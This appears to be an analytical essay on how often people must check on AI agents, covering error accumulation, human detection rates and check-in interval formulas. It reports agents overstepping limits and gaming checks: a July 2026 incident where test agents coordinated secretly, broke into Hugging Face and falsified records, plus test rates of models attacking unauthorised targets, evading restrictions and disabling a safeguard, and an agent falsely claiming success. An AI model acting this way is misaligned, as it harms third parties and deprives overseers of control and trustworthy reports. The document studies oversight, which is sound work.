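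Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. OpenAI's current models also reason before they answer, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for leading agents than it was for most models in the experiment. But the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. That is easier when adding numbers than when writing a program, because new code has to work with the code the agent wrote earlier. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning among agents in more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping.

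Self-conditioning would leave more errors to find when a human checks in late, but it would not shorten neglect time, which depends on when the first uncorrected error occurs. Suppose an agent makes an uncorrected error in 1% of its steps, and the first such error triples the rate to 3%. Over 70 steps it makes 1.1 errors on average, compared with 0.7 at a constant rate. Over 280 steps it makes 6.5, compared with 2.8, so a run four times as long leaves about six times as many errors to find.

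### Documents that get worse with each edit

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up in a document that nobody checks. They took real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music, and asked 19 models to make pairs of edits, the second of which should undo the first. In one pair, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. The researchers scored how well each model restored the original content. Harmless changes, such as writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, did not lower the score, but changing the amount to 800 g did.

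Each document went through ten pairs, or 20 edits. The results for the three best models were:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

The last column shows how much would have remained if every pair of edits had destroyed the same share of the surviving content as the first pair did. All three models kept more than that. Opus 4.6 lost 20.5 points over the first ten edits but only 6.4 over the next ten. In these averages, damage accumulates more slowly over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. The experiment's design may explain some of the slowdown, because most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits. Later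 rounds therefore repeated earlier ones and may have hit parts that were already spoiled.

Performance in short trials poorly predicted performance in long runs. GPT-5's score fell from 91.5% after two edits to 48.3% after 20, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1% to 64.1%. A team that plans to leave an agent alone for a day should therefore test it on runs of about a day.

The damage also depended heavily on the kind of document. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss. But even the best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept a score of at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

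In the main experiment, the models rewrote whole documents without tools. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the final scores fell by another 6 points on average. Their software was basic, and a commercial agent might do better. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones are better at finding details in very long texts. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 96.3% on one such test, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can find every detail in a document and still damage it while editing.

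### Losing track of the job

A false belief can do more damage than an editing mistake because the agent bases many later decisions on it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. It searched for a nonexistent support team, sent urgent emails to executives and decided to close the business, which it announced at message 245 of 1,076. The simulation kept charging fees, and at message 311 the agent was protesting that they were unauthorised. More than three-quarters of the run came after the announcement, and a person checking in could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

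Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and in its best run it managed the business well. *AutoVend* (2026) gives more recent evidence from a harder version of the job, in which an agent runs a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple stock-control rule, which suggests that some routine jobs are better left to an ordinary program. The result doesn't prove that those agents got worse over time, since an agent that ordered badly from the first day could do just as poorly.

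Long-range plans are especially vulnerable to early mistakes. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has a correct answer to compare them with, so an early error can affect every later step before anyone notices.

An agent can also drift from its original goal. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its limits. It says Astra is better at adding new instructions to old ones, but gives no figures. A check-in can therefore cause drift as well as correct it. A person who changes an agent's instructions partway through should repeat any limits that still apply.

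### How runs recover

Agents repair many of their own mistakes, as in the coding runs described earlier, and the person or software in charge can make recovery more likely. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, telling models to check their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, but deleting earlier turns from the conversation reduced it. This suggests that an agent may do better if it restarts in a new conversation without the old mistakes.

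Starting an agent with a fresh context does not repair files it has already damaged. Laban and colleagues ran every edit in a separate session, so the models never saw their earlier conversations, but the models still received the damaged document and damaged it further. Recovery requires a test that exposes the damage or a clean copy to restore.

Restarting can also lose useful information. Agents have usually summarized the earlier conversation when it became too long for the model. OpenAI says each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed, and the agent may then try the same fix again. With Astra, OpenAI's Codex can keep notes from one context to the next and search the earlier conversation. OpenAI has not published an experiment showing how many errors this prevents.

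Notes can also preserve a mistake. If the vending-machine agent had written down that its business was closed, a restart would not have corrected the error. A restart is safer when someone has first checked the files and read the notes.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

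Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

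OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's investigation give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage, and OpenAI's staff open a security incident |
| 6–7 July | Staff replace the affected service, which also wipes the messages, and restart testing |
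| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents have been doing |

The activity became an attack within three days, but OpenAI took 11 days to discover it. The agent that started the main board had been able to leave messages for seven hours before it used them to ask for help with a task it had judged impossible. Anyone who checked its work during those hours could have found it stuck. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, so a person who checked once a day could have missed the whole increase.

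More frequent checks would have helped only if the people checking had understood what they saw. Staff saw warning signs in May and dealt with an outage in July, but the people responding to the outage did not know what the message board was or why it mattered. OpenAI had software that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

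METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did. Some reasoned that reporting it was not their task, or saw no easy way to do so. It therefore makes sense to give agents a way to report misconduct, but it would be unsafe to rely on them to use it.

We can't separate the effect of running for a long time from the effect of being stuck on an impossible task in this incident. Many of these agents ran for days, and OpenAI says some took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with easier tasks had less reason to keep going or to cheat, so we can't use the incident to estimate an hourly rate of serious harm.

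The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its products include, and it later found that adding the usual software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It is unclear how far the agents would have gone, because many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down.

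### How errors spread between agents

Adding agents to a group creates more chances both to catch mistakes and to spread them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and that agents built on similar models may share the same weaknesses. The July incident includes examples of both error correction and error spread, though it was not a controlled experiment.

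The agents were fairly good at correcting claims that events soon disproved. When one predicted that many of their computers would reset at a certain time, others quickly reported that the prediction was wrong. They dropped the theory that a lack of memory caused the resets once enough counterexamples appeared. When one agent apparently crashed its own run with a risky experiment, others warned the group not to repeat it.

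The agents did not correct their false belief about the scorer because an agent received no further turns after it submitted an answer, so it could not report back on how the scoring had gone. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. METR also describes an agent that inherited another agent's notes and decided not to check some source code because its "predecessor" had already done so. Each agent that trusts such notes can make a claim look better supported without adding any evidence.

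METR found that agents' ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did. OpenAI reports that one agent paused over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. However, some agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

Agents are also less reliable at reviewing other agents than one might expect. METR had more very long transcripts than its staff could read in six days, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described a malicious submission that had an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had made it sound too serious. METR believes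 that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the records of what they had done. All the known cases were small experiments meant to help deceive the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A reviewer, human or AI, should therefore check the files and accounts themselves as well as the agent's log.

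### Whether newer models stay within their task

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. It chose the hardest security tasks and planted another copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that copy took considerable effort, so a model could hardly do it by accident. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, gives a higher figure for Sol at its maximum reasoning effort, along with results from related tests:

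| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |

The improvement is large and appears in several kinds of test, including some that OpenAI built after it finished training Astra. The July incident is therefore a poor guide to what Astra would do in the same position. But the exceeded-target test records only whether a model attacked, not how long it had been working, so it cannot show how long Astra can safely run unattended. The published results also don't cover the internal research model used by about 95% of the agents in the incident.

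The 0% score may also be partly due to the test itself. Astra often reasoned about whether its task was deliberately impossible, and a model may behave better when it reasons that it might be in a test than it would in ordinary work. OpenAI warns that the result covers only two planted systems and is limited evidence about other situations.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding requests and had each model produce the next turn. Its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 73 cases (about one in 740) and by Astra in 34 (about one in 1,600). In one case, Astra changed a safeguard so that it could release unreviewed code. At Astra's rate, a company that gave it 1,000 such requests a day would see a serious case every day or two. The estimate covers only one turn of each conversation, so it provides little evidence of whether the risk rises during a long run.

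The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate could be lower in real work. But the institute notes that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits.

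Astra often asked the user for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated. The same could happen overnight if an agent asks a question and nobody is awake to answer. A team that uses automatic replies to keep its agents working should make sure that none of the replies could be read as approval.

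## What a person notices at a check-in

Even when someone is awake to answer an agent's question, a check-in helps only if that person notices what is wrong. The chance of that is the detection probability, or q. (In the definition of neglect time, the same letter stood for the acceptable share of runs with errors.)

If a person has the same chance q of noticing an error at every check-in, finding it takes 1/q check-ins on average. That is two check-ins when q is 0.5 and five when q is 0.2. At 0.5, one error in eight is still unnoticed after three check-ins. The person has only one chance to catch an irreversible action.

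An average q can be misleading, because some errors are much harder to notice than others. In the "like" button job, a developer who clicks the button once sees the count go from 0 to 1, as it should. The fault appears only when the same member clicks twice, so a developer who repeats the single click at every check-in will never find it. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy to notice, with a q of 0.75, and half are hard, with a q of 0.08. The average q is about 0.42, which suggests that it takes an average of 2.4 check-ins to notice an error. The true average is 6.9, because the hard errors take an average of 12.5.

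Many organisations depend heavily on people to notice errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### Reviewing finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records each step as text with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

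In the first study, people ran three jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the child's price after failing to find it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

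The second study tested three shorter displays of what the agent had done. A flowchart showed the order of its actions. A citation display linked each part of a written answer to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People then judged whether the agent's answers were right.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
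|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, and people spent longer on the specification, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks or the extra time. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process, which may be why it did worst.

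In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that added the specification and links to the original record of steps. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so q was 54% both times. The small gain came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers.

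With the new display, people who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but people who missed one were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because of the green ticks beside the requirements, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. With only 11 missed errors in each condition, the size of the rise is very uncertain.

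Programmers did no better in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39%) and recognised four more but failed to fix them. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

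In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed the fault, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but often it could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

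The tasks were short and the faults were planted, and people fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task. Neither experiment gives a q that a team could adopt, but the results make it hard to defend a plan that assumes q is near 1.

### Approving one action at a time

People seem to notice even less when an agent asks permission for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

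The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people who had long sessions and people who had short ones. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, q would have to be several times higher in ordinary use for approval requests to be a strong safeguard.

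People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Distinguishing careful approvals from reflexive ones requires planting errors or later reviewing what people approved.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger is apparently not enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, but the survey compared how the same people reviewed code and approved actions.

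*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

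Approval fatigue is the usual name for paying less attention as requests pile up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software that treats them as a sign of trust could loosen its limits for the wrong reason. One remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that confining Claude Code to a sandbox and automatically approving actions inside it cut requests by 84%. But even when fresh, the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands, so fewer requests alone would probably not raise q much.

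### Why overseers stop noticing

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent makes a person worse at supervising it. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's actions are safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person's skills sharp, so the person gradually becomes less able to judge that work.

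They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when they train the next model, a tired person's approval counts as much as a careful person's. Later models may then learn to write confident, simple summaries that people skim and accept.

The argument builds on older research on people and automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it needs help. Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 that operators who are "out of the loop", watching a process instead of carrying it out, lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what it means. Other studies found that people monitor automation less closely when it is usually right, and when they are busy with something else, as anyone supervising several agents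 will be.

Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of over-reliance within a single session. When a hidden fault came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But an agent that is usually right will usually have just done a task correctly when a person checks in, as it had for the second group.

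The evidence for the loss of situation awareness is weaker. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did half the tasks themselves on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share their data, and watched recordings of an agent doing the other half. They reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time when watching, compared with 59% when working alone. Some said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Yet when watching, they avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of 16 tasks and less often in two. This was partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which can prevent harm even when the person doesn't understand what was wrong.

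Testing the claim that skills fade would take long studies of people who oversee agents, but Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other fields and on people's own accounts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. But people with more experience of using agents did neither better nor worse, so the experiment gives no sign that using agents had already harmed their judgement.

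People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, though Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. The programmers did improve, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain, but telling people what they missed takes little effort and looks promising.

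### What raises detection

Programmers readily spotted faulty code when tests failed, but passing tests also reassure people about code the tests don't cover. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and Wu and colleagues note that even some of these developers took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. Tests written by an AI system can make code easier to judge. People in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reported less mental effort when they had such tests, though this does not mean that they found more errors. A person who starts from the requirements is more likely to write the test that matters, which for the "like" button is one member clicking twice.

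Summaries of the agent's actions save time and are most useful for deciding where to look. But the 54% detection rate with both of Magentic-UI's displays gives no reason to expect a higher q. Explanations can add work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, whatever their experience, because they had to read the code and compare the explanation with it.

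Reviewing an agent's plan may work better than reviewing each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, although many of the plan rejections may be matters of preference. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent in a study of 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at correcting the ones that occurred. The benefit seems to come more from preventing errors than from noticing them.

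Asking the agent for evidence helps only if a person can check the evidence without trusting the agent. In *CURA* (2026), an agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming the job was complete, and ended none by admitting failure. Evidence can also wrongly reassure people. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some people accepted wrong answers because evidence was on the screen, whether or not it settled the question.

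A person can instead check a few jobs in depth. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time went on the repair. No experiment here measured sampling, but arithmetic shows when it helps. Suppose a thorough check finds 90% of errors and a team applies it to one job in five. The team finds only 18% of one-off errors, fewer than it would find by giving every job a quick look with a q of 0.4. If the same fault recurs in ten jobs, however, the team has an 86% chance of finding it at least once, while a quick look may miss it every time.

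People can't easily tell from an agent's accuracy how much of its work to review. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The largest measured gain comes from having a second model check risky actions in place of the user, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In Anthropic's experiment, this model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised detection to just 89.6%. People tended to miss the same commands as the model, so a human reader is a poor backup for it.

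The model did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. The model checks for dangerous actions rather than faulty work, so it would probably stop the email to 3,000 members but would find nothing to block in the click counter.

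A model with a broader job interrupts more often. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models supervised agents as they worked and could step in to prevent damage. They raised false alarms in 21 of the 149 cases (14%) where the agent would have succeeded. The two best supervisors reasoned longest at each checkpoint, so a quick automated check may have the same weakness as a quick human one.

A team can measure its own q by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 10 of 20, q is probably between 0.3 and 0.7. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including those that pass the tests, and someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss before the work is used. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of threats to X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs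 a break, a different task or more training.

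## How to calculate the interval between check-ins

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of 86 deployed agent systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The right number of steps depends on what a check-in costs and how much loss it prevents, which a short calculation can compare.

### The best fixed interval

The calculation uses the cost of one check-in (c), the failure rate (λ), and the loss per minute (w) while the agent keeps running after an error it will not correct. A team can estimate λ from its own logs. We assume for now that every check-in finds and corrects any error.

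Checking every τ minutes costs c/τ per minute of running. An error is about as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average the agent runs for another τ/2 minutes before someone finds it. Errors therefore cost λwτ/2 per minute:

cost per minute = c/τ + λwτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

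τ = √(2c/(λw))

Suppose an agent makes one uncorrected error per 480 minutes of running, and each check-in takes 10 minutes. A minute of spoiled running counts as much as a minute of the operator's time, so w is 1. The best interval is √(2 × 10 × 480), or about 98 minutes. For each hour the agent runs, check-ins then take about 6 minutes of the operator's time, and errors spoil about 6 minutes of running.

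Two fields derived this formula in different ways. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) asked how often a long computation should save its state in case it crashes. A crash destroys the work since the last save, which is half an interval on average. At a computer centre Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

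In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied a machine whose failure goes unnoticed until the next inspection, so the loss comes after the failure instead of before it. Their model, which Kaio and Osaki restate in *Inspection policies* (1988), covers many patterns of failure but takes trial and error to solve. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook on maintenance, shows that the model leads to approximately the same square root when the failure rate is constant.

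A team that throws away everything since the last check-in whenever it finds an error loses the sound work done before the error as well as the spoiled work done after it. This doubles the average loss and shortens the best interval to √(c/(λw)), or 69 minutes.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived this version for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Astra got about 5% of the steps wrong. When a check used 1, 4 or 16 times as many resources as a step, the best of the tested intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicted. A program did the checking without error, so the result supports the formula but provides little evidence about human reviewers.

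The square root is a good approximation. For the agent with one error per 480 minutes, an exact calculation gives 105 minutes instead of 98, which reduces the combined loss from check-ins and errors by less than 1%. For the invented forum log, with an error about every 76 minutes, the exact answer is 48 minutes instead of 39, but the losses still differ by less than 2%.

Many jobs end before the first check-in is due, and someone will check the result anyway. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) prove in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that saves in a fixed amount of work are best spaced equally. The same approach works for check-ins. In the 98-minute example, a job shorter than about 139 minutes needs only the final check. A 150-minute job should have check-ins at minutes 75 and 150, not at 98 and 150.

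An agent that fails more often needs checks even in short jobs. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people oversee simulated agents on jobs of 8 to 16 steps, assuming the agents got 7% to 12.5% of their steps wrong. With a single check at the end, the average job took 265 seconds. Using a model of the users' time to place checks cut that to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the job 4.5% slower.

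### What to count as a cost

Some parts of a check-in, such as stopping other work and remembering what the job was, take the same time however long the agent has run. Other parts, mostly reading, take longer after a longer run. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each check took 38% less time when people checked along the way, because they had only the latest steps to consider.

If reading time grows in proportion to the run, only the fixed part of the check-in time belongs in the formula, because an operator spends the same total time reading four hours of work in one sitting or in four. In the earlier invented example, a check-in took 8 minutes after a 15-minute run and 24 minutes after an hour. A straight line through those figures gives a fixed part of 2.7 minutes, plus about 0.36 minutes for each minute of running. With one error per 480 minutes, the best interval is 51 minutes, whereas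 putting the whole 24 minutes into the formula would give 152 minutes.

The value of w depends on what the agent's time is worth and how hard the damage is to repair. The 98-minute interval doubles to 196 if a minute of spoiled running matters a quarter as much as a minute of the operator's time, and halves to 49 if each spoiled minute takes four minutes to repair.

### Missed errors and growing damage

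When a check-in misses an error, the agent runs for another full interval before anyone has a second chance to find it. With a detection probability of q, finding an error takes 1/q check-ins on average. The first comes after half an interval and each later one after a full interval, so the error lasts τ(1/q − 1/2) minutes on average. The best interval becomes:

τ = √(c/(λw(1/q − 1/2)))

Kaio and Osaki's formula for imperfect inspections reduces to this one when the inspection itself takes no time. For the agent with one error per 480 minutes, it gives:

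| Detection probability | Best interval | Average time an error lasts | Total cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 minutes | 49 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 0.5 | 57 minutes | 85 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 0.2 | 33 minutes | 147 minutes | 37 minutes |

Checking more often only partly makes up for poor detection. At a q of 0.2, errors last three times as long as they would with perfect checks, even though the person checks three times as often.

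A longer check-in can reduce the total time lost if it finds more errors. For example, if a 20-minute check-in finds 90% of errors and a 10-minute one finds half, the best interval for the longer check-in is 125 minutes, and the total time lost is 19 minutes per hour, compared with 21 for the shorter one. The better check-in is the one with the lower value of c × (1/q − 1/2), where c is its length and q is the fraction of errors it finds.

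Some errors are much harder to notice than others, so a team should average 1/q over the different kinds of error instead of using the average q. In the earlier example, half the errors had a q of 0.75 and half had a q of 0.08. Using the average q gives an interval of 50 minutes, but averaging 1/q gives 27 minutes.

The formula also treats q as fixed, although *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. If shortening the interval from 98 minutes to 57 lowered q from 0.5 to 0.4, the total cost would rise slightly.

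Damage can also speed up as the agent builds more work on an error. If the damage after t minutes is kt², the average loss per error is kτ²/3, and the best interval is:

τ = ∛(3c/(2λk))

When k is 1/60, an error wastes 15 minutes if it is caught after half an hour, 60 minutes after an hour and 240 minutes after two hours. With perfect checks, the best interval for the same agent is about 76 minutes.

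### A limit for serious harm

The chance of serious harm should set a separate limit on the interval, because if w included serious harm, enough saved operator time could justify it. If the chance of serious harm is h per hour and the team accepts a chance of at most ε in any one run, the run can last about ε/h hours. With h at one in 1,000 and ε at 0.1%, the limit is one hour, so the team should use that instead of the 98 minutes that minimise cost.

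After 300 hours without serious harm, h could still be as high as about one in 100 per hour, at 95% confidence. The longest interval between check-ins would then be six minutes.

This limit does not protect against a single action that does serious harm at once. An agent with about a 0.1% chance of causing such harm each hour has about a 0.8% chance over an eight-hour day, whether a human checks in every hour, every minute, or not at all, because no later check-in undoes the harm. A human must approve such an action beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

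Check-ins do help when harm takes time to develop. Suppose the agent in the "like" button job had scheduled its mass email to go out an hour later. Hourly check-ins would give a person one chance to cancel it, while check-ins every 15 minutes would give four. If q is 0.5 and the chances are independent, the person would stop the email 50% of the time with hourly check-ins and 94% of the time with check-ins every 15 minutes.

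Other faults do no harm until something else happens. Nakagawa's chapter considers a hospital's standby generator, which can fail unnoticed but puts nobody at risk until the power goes out. One way to schedule inspections is to choose the longest interval for which the chance that the generator is broken when the power goes out stays below ε.

An agent could break a forum's backups in the same way. If it does so once per 1,000 hours and every check-in would reveal the fault, the backups are broken for a share λτ/2 of the time, where λ is the rate of this fault alone and τ is the time between check-ins. Keeping that share to 0.1% requires a check-in every two hours.

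### Saved states and rollback

A saved state is a copy of the agent's work that someone can restore. Saved states lengthen the best interval because a team that finds an error can go back to just before it, instead of discarding the whole run. In the example, this raises the interval from 69 to 98 minutes. If restoring a copy is also quicker than repairing the damage by hand, w falls and the interval can be even longer.

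Software can save the agent's work far more often than a person can check it. With a copy every five minutes, a 98-minute run leaves about 20 copies. The person can find the last good one in about five checks by opening the middle copy, seeing whether the error is already there, and repeating this with the earlier or later half.

The oldest saved copy must predate any undetected error, because copies made after the error contain it too. Aupy and colleagues modelled a large computer that made an error every 8.8 hours on average, took about 18 minutes to detect each one and kept only its last three copies. Saving about every 100 minutes left a one in 2,617 chance of having no good copy at some point in ten days of work.

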